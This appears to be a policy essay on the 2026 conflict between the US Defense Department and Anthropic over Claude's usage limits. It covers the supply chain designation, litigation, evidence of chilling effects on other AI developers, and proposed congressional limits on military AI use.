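Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, proposed an amendment to the Defense Production Act soon after Trump and Hegseth acted against Anthropic. The amendment would have barred federal agencies from blacklisting companies for refusing to deploy high-risk technology products. It failed in committee, where one opponent said Congress had not yet "figured out what to do on artificial intelligence", according to *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote*.

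The amendment would have directly protected the kind of refusal Anthropic made. The term "high-risk" is a problem, though, because a supplier and a general may disagree about whether it is riskier to use a system or do without it. An agency would also still need to be free to exclude a company that openly refused a use but had secretly damaged its product.

The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association for technology companies, asked for a different limit. It wrote in a letter, quoted in NOTUS's *Republicans Want to Protect the AI Industry*, that emergency powers such as supply chain designations are for "genuine emergencies" and typically for foreign adversaries. Restricting Section 4713 to foreign adversaries would prevent another designation like Anthropic's, but the government then could not use this power against an American company that actually planned sabotage.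 Congress could instead adopt Judge Henderson's reading and require deception or hostile intent, whatever the company's nationality.

Legis1 reported that senators from both parties on the Armed Services Committee planned to address AI suppliers in the annual defence policy bill. It also said the Congressional Research Service had suggested that lawmakers might review how the designation powers apply to domestic companies. Such a review could also cover the urgency exception. If the defence department had to state specific facts showing why a supplier could not have a week to reply, it could still act in a real emergency, and a court could check those facts.

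## Does executive pressure undermine regulatory norms?

The proposals to narrow the designation powers rest on a belief that Hegseth's treatment of Anthropic harmed more than one company. Put in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Sound regulation works through general rules that companies can know in advance. A body with authority makes them, gives reasons and accepts review.
2. A leader who presses one company through its contracts bypasses those safeguards.
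3. Other companies then loosen their safety policies or keep quiet, because they fear the same treatment.
4. The damage therefore spreads beyond the contract in dispute.

Someone can accept the claims about law and still doubt the claims about how companies behave, for which the evidence is much thinner.

### General rules and decisions about one company

Regulators often lawfully act against single companies. A safety agency can order one carmaker to recall a faulty model, and a health inspector can close one restaurant. These decisions fit the norm because the regulator applies an existing standard that covers every other company in the same business.

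The US Constitution forbids bills of attainder, which are laws that punish a named person without a trial. The Society for the Rule of Law, a legal advocacy group, argued in a brief that Hegseth's designation broke this ban and was "punishment, not agency process". This argument stretches the clause, which mainly limits legislatures, and Judge Lin ruled on other grounds. The group recognised the department's right to refuse a product, so it was objecting to the penalty and not to the choice of supplier.

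The norm is weaker for everyday purchases, since nobody expects an agency to publish a rule before it picks one chatbot over another. In its *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the Foundation for American Innovation offers a more modest version of the premise. It accepts that the department's power over supply chain risks deserves "serious respect", but points out that Congress also specified when and how officials may use it. This is hard to dispute, because officials should follow any procedure Congress has written for singling out a company.

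### How a threat skips the safeguards

The government can set contract terms without bypassing regulatory safeguards. Hegseth's January memorandum set the same terms for every AI supplier, and the General Services Administration narrowed its AI clause after two rounds of public comment. The safeguards failed when Hegseth threatened a security designation to win a contract term.

The law behind Section 4713 offered him a slower way to exclude a supplier, which four technology trade associations describe in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026). The defense secretary, the homeland security secretary and the director of national intelligence can each issue an order that bars purchases of a product or requires its removal from government systems. Before issuing one, they must consult the Federal Acquisition Security Council, which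 Congress created to investigate supply chain risks. They must also weigh a list of factors about the product's safety, reliability and security, and give the supplier 30 days' notice.

Section 4713 also normally requires 30 days' notice, but it lets an agency head act without the council on a single purchase or a class of purchases. Hegseth used this section and declared the matter urgent. His department then ordered Claude off all its systems, which looked much like a removal order issued without the council.

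The D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion, so he was allowed to do this under current law. It was still poor regulation, because he avoided the steps that catch mistakes. The government claimed that Anthropic could switch off a model during an operation, but stopped defending that claim within weeks. A council with no part in the contract talks would probably have questioned it at the start.

TechNet and the other associations went further, arguing that if an agency can turn a contract dispute into a supply chain risk, the procurement system Congress built "protects no one". That is too strong, because Judge Lin enforced much of the system against Hegseth, and the exclusion that survived covers one department and its contractors. But the safeguards seem to have given Anthropic little protection before the decision, when it most needed them.

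### Have other developers changed their policies?

Much of the evidence of fear consists of predictions. In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the measures would "chill open deliberation" and professional debate about catastrophic misuse of AI. They know the field well, and their silence would matter. But they were supporting one side in a lawsuit, and the measures had not deterred them from signing.

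The government did not dispute that the measures would deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking, but that test does not require proof that anyone was actually deterred. The D.C. Circuit considered actual effects when it refused emergency relief in April, finding that Anthropic "does not show that its speech has been chilled" during the case, MeriTalk reported.

Anthropic kept speaking publicly about AI's dangers, and when it filed to sell shares to the public in October, its prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from the technology. About 94 of the roughly 300 pages dealt with risks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). But Anthropic can afford two federal lawsuits, so its conduct is a poor guide to how a smaller company would behave.

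Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief for Anthropic in Washington, "in their personal capacities" according to the D.C. Circuit's docket. They may have thought it too risky to involve their employers, or they may have had no authority to speak for them. Silence is hard to document because an engineer who decides not to publish a warning does not file a court declaration about it. The lack of proven examples is therefore only weak evidence that the measures frightened nobody.

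The documented changes in safety terms are in Defense Department contracts, and they are not clear evidence that the companies acted out of fear. Anthropic gave up most of its own restrictions before Hegseth threatened it, and xAI and OpenAI were willing to accept the department's clause before he signed the designation.

Google's agreement in April is the most likely case of a company conceding out of fear, because its managers had seen what happened to a competitor that refused. But they also had a commercial reason to sign, since the department was looking for suppliers to replace Claude.

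A developer can accept a permissive contract without changing its published usage policy, as Anthropic's looser terms for defence customers show. A change in a published policy after February 2026 would therefore be stronger evidence than any of these contracts, but the date alone would not show that pressure had caused it, because AI companies also revise their policies for other reasons, including new products and competition. The most convincing proof would be internal messages or testimony that managers wanted to keep a limit but dropped it because of what had happened to Anthropic. Lin's summary of the evidence on chilling includes no such messages or testimony.

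Government action changed behaviour in June by encouraging caution. After the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models, the cloud computing analyst David Linthicum described to Fortune (2026) a "chilling effect" on research, and the magazine suggested that OpenAI might hesitate over its next release. OpenAI did limit a release that month, but it did so because the White House had asked it to.

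The claim that other companies loosened their safety policies out of fear is plausible but unproven. Hegseth's treatment of Anthropic gave every supplier a reason to be careful, and at least some probably noticed.

### Customers, contractors and a company that kept growing

The commercial effects are better documented. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that, before Lin blocked the measures on 26 March, defence contractors had begun reviewing their use of Claude and many had looked for ways to stop using it. At least a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries, and investors raised the same ones.

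However, customers who inquired did not necessarily cancel. More than 1,000 corporate clients each spend over $1 million a year on Claude, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. Lin's example of an actual loss was the partner that switched models for its Food and Drug Administration work.

Anthropic forecast that it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars of its total revenue for 2026, if every measure took full effect. Lin's injunction prevented that. The forecast needs similar caution because its range is very wide and Anthropic needed to show the court serious harm.

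By October, Anthropic was saying it had already lost billions of dollars in business, according to CNA. In its prospectus, the company said only that it "may experience material revenue losses", according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Nolan adds that the company warned that customers might delay or abandon purchases or demand extra contractual protection. Companies list possible harms in prospectuses partly to protect themselves from investors' lawsuits, so these warnings do not show that the losses occurred.

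Anthropic grew very quickly in the same months. MediaPost reported in June that its annualised revenue had reached $47 billion, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. In April, the month after the designation, Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time, according to data from the payments company Ramp cited in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that the company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of the year. It also lost $80.7 billion in that period, but it has made a loss every year since its founding, so the loss doesn't show how much the dispute cost.

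Parts of the government also stayed interested in working with Anthropic. The company announced its Mythos model on 7 April and briefed officials at several agencies. Ten days later, Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together. According to news reports from around that time, which Anthropic filed in court, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Mythos. NASA had cut off at least some access to Claude weeks earlier.

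These facts are strong evidence that the government did not cripple Anthropic. They don't show that the measures were harmless, because Lin suspended the broadest ones after a month and the company might have grown even faster without the dispute. Anthropic also had a product that customers badly wanted. A supplier with an ordinary product and one large defence customer could lose most of its business under the same treatment.

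The effects on companies outside the dispute matter more to the argument. TechNet and its fellow associations reported terminated contracts and frozen partnerships. They said their members had spent weeks interpreting social media posts and working out whether to rebuild products made with Claude's help. The associations represent companies that use Claude and sell to the government, so they had an interest in emphasizing the disruption. Still, their account is believable, because the department's rules cover anything a contractor uses to perform a contract, and neither post explained what that meant for products Claude had helped write.

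The associations also predicted that technology companies would "rationally recalculate" whether government work was worth the risk. The largest AI developers did not leave, and by 1 May the department had agreements with eight companies for its classified networks. Suppliers that want to set their own limits may be more likely to stay away, since they now know what can happen to a company that refuses, but nobody counts the companies that decide not to bid.

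The September ruling could spread the effect further, because the majority's reading could cover many software suppliers that had no part in the dispute over Claude. Anthropic exaggerates when it claims, in a passage quoted by The Vanguard USA, that the reading "presumptively reaches every government contractor".

So the harm extended beyond Anthropic's contract, at least for a time. There is good evidence of confusion and extra costs in March and April, but weak evidence of lasting damage to the market.

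### Should elected officials outrank company terms?

The America First Policy Institute supports the government on grounds of democratic accountability. O’Neill (2026), in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, wrote that control over military operations "can’t rest with a private permission structure". On this view, a company that builds world-changing technology, sells it to the military and calls itself indispensable cannot decide when the country may use that technology to defend itself.

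After Lin's August ruling, Joel Thayer, a senior fellow, refined the argument in a statement published by the America First Policy Institute. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to a supplier that becomes embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Emil Michael made the same point when he welcomed the September ruling. MeriTalk quoted him as saying that no private company would "insert their opinions in the chain of command".

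Anthropic's own warnings strengthen this argument. Foretek (2026) reported that in November a think tank allied with Trump cited the company's statements about the dangers of AI when it urged the full D.C. Circuit not to rehear the case. If a technology might threaten human survival, there is a good argument that elected governments should control it rather than rely on a supplier's terms of service.

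Officials' accountability to voters gives them a good reason to reject Anthropic's terms, but not to punish the company for offering them or to skip the procedures Congress wrote. Members of Congress also answer to voters, and they decided when a secretary may exclude a supplier. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers, who have experience running the armed forces, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

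Thayer's concession also narrows the disagreement. If a company may decline the government's business, the remaining problem is how an embedded supplier should leave. A contract can address this by requiring the supplier to keep its product available for a fixed period while the government finds a replacement.

A related objection is that usage policies are private rules nobody voted for, and they do badly on several of the standards that critics apply to Hegseth. Anthropic can revise its policy, and it gave different terms to different customers. It is somewhat inconsistent to demand notice and comment from a government buyer while defending rules that a company can change by updating a web page.

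Anthropic's policy and Hegseth's clause differ in the consequences of rejecting them. A customer that rejects Anthropic's policy has to use another model. When Anthropic rejected Hegseth's clause, he tried to stop other companies from dealing with it, even on matters unrelated to defence. Private terms become more like law as customers lose alternatives, but the department had at least two alternatives to Anthropic by the end of February.

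Defenders of the administration also say that a buyer may choose its suppliers. Many of Anthropic's supporters agree. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026), a free-market group, wrote in its brief that the government may refuse to deal with companies that cannot meet its terms, and has no duty to "bankroll any particular business model". It complained that officials had gone beyond ending a contract and boycotted the company across the government. The right to choose suppliers therefore justifies replacing Claude, and perhaps keeping it out of subcontractors' military work, but does not explain the rest of the government's actions.

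Finally, on this view, regulatory norms survived because courts can correct officials who go too far. In a brief described by Gibson Dunn (2026), 149 former judges argued that ordinary judicial review has no exception for national security, and Thayer agreed that invoking it cannot end review. Lin blocked Hegseth's ban on military contractors within a month.

Court review limits the damage from executive pressure when a company sues, but does little when a company gives in. Even companies that sue get only partial protection. The Section 4713 exclusion remained in force throughout the litigation, and eight months after the designation Anthropic was still asking for a rehearing. A start-up with one defence contract might sign the clause instead of suing, and then no court would review the threat.

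### When a supplier has too much power

The power of AI companies over governments deserves equal attention. A few companies control the most capable AI models, and governments increasingly depend on them. Nolan reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that AI could "concentrate power and wealth both within and between countries".

Suppose one developer had a model far better than any other at finding weaknesses in software, and would not let the government use it to protect a particular kind of network. Officials could not buy an equivalent, so the developer's managers, whom voters cannot remove, would decide which public systems got the best protection. O'Neill's argument would be much harder to answer in that case than it was when Hegseth could turn to other vendors.

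Pressure from a president is an unreliable remedy because it works best on companies the government can do without. Trump did not carry out his threat against SpaceX because the Defense Department and NASA needed the company. Anthropic was easier to exclude, at least once other developers had agreed to the Defense Department's terms. A leader who relies on threats will therefore tend to discipline replaceable suppliers and spare those with the most power over the state.

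Excluding a supplier also leaves the government more dependent on those that remain. The government would do better to keep several suppliers for each important task and secure the right to keep running an installed model until a replacement is ready. Contracts could also require suppliers to disclose changes in what a new version of a model will refuse to do. These terms would bind hostile companies and also friendly ones, which may not stay friendly after an election.

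### What a statute could settle

Defenders of the administration can argue that Congress has left a gap in the law, that somebody has to fill it until the law changes, and that an accountable secretary is a better choice than a company's chief executive. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, also blamed Congress for the gap, telling defence officials at a hearing that they had "really no law" to guide their use of AI, according to Newswav.

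On 17 March Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act. The bill would stop the department from using AI to spy on Americans or launch nuclear weapons, and from firing autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation (Office of Senator Elissa Slotkin, 2026). It would cover both of Anthropic's limits, but its rationale goes further on weapons. Anthropic's position rested on current models being unreliable, whereas the office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) says some decisions must stay with people "regardless of the merits of AI-enabled decision-making".

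The department replied that it already complied. Sean Parnell, a department official, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If that is true, a statute would barely restrict what the department wants to do, and it would also bind the next secretary, who might have different interests.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, proposed a similar bill in June. It had no co-sponsors, and she planned to offer parts of it as amendments to the annual defence policy bill, according to Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026).

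The Senate Armed Services Committee had already put AI limits into its own draft. Slotkin took this as a sign of bipartisan agreement, since the committee's starting text normally leaves out controversial proposals (NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*). The draft would ban AI from launching nuclear weapons and from applying lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the draft would also ban using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States.

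The weapons language is weaker than Anthropic's limit. The phrase "appropriate levels" comes from the department's Directive 3000.09 and could allow a weapon to choose its target without a person approving the shot, if commanders had exercised enough judgment earlier. The surveillance ban sounds broader than Anthropic's because it covers more than mass surveillance. But the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes it as less specific than rival Democratic proposals, so its effect would depend largely on how officials interpreted it.

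On 5 June Trump ordered the Pentagon to remove unnecessary barriers to deploying AI quickly and to produce a new version of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, Small Wars Journal (2026) reported. A looser directive could loosen the department's "any lawful use" contracts. The committee adopted an amendment by Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, that would write the directive's requirement of human oversight into law. If the amendment were enacted, Trump could not remove that requirement by memorandum.

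A statute would have advantages over both sides' contract terms. It would apply to every supplier, so a cautious developer would not lose work to a less cautious one, and Michael would get the uniform terms he wanted. Even the "any lawful use" clause would help enforce it, because a use that Congress had banned would no longer be lawful.

Enforcing a statute that limits military use of AI would depend heavily on inspectors general and congressional committees, because much of that use is secret and few people could prove in court that the defence department had broken the law. The statute also couldn't anticipate every way a new model might fail, although Congress passes a defence policy bill every year and could revise the limits. Unless lawmakers also changed the rules on supply chain risk, a defence secretary could still exclude a company for refusing a use that remained legal.

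The Senate committee approved the defence bill by 18 votes to 9, with Kelly voting against it because of its cost. On 14 July the full Senate failed to open debate on the bill, 50 to 46, as Democrats objected to the war with Iran and the level of spending. The House passed its own version eight days later, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The House bill would create a programme for reporting AI failures and vulnerabilities. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House bill with the Senate committee's draft. Both chambers must agree on one text before it goes to Trump, who would then decide whether to sign limits on the policy he had ordered in June.
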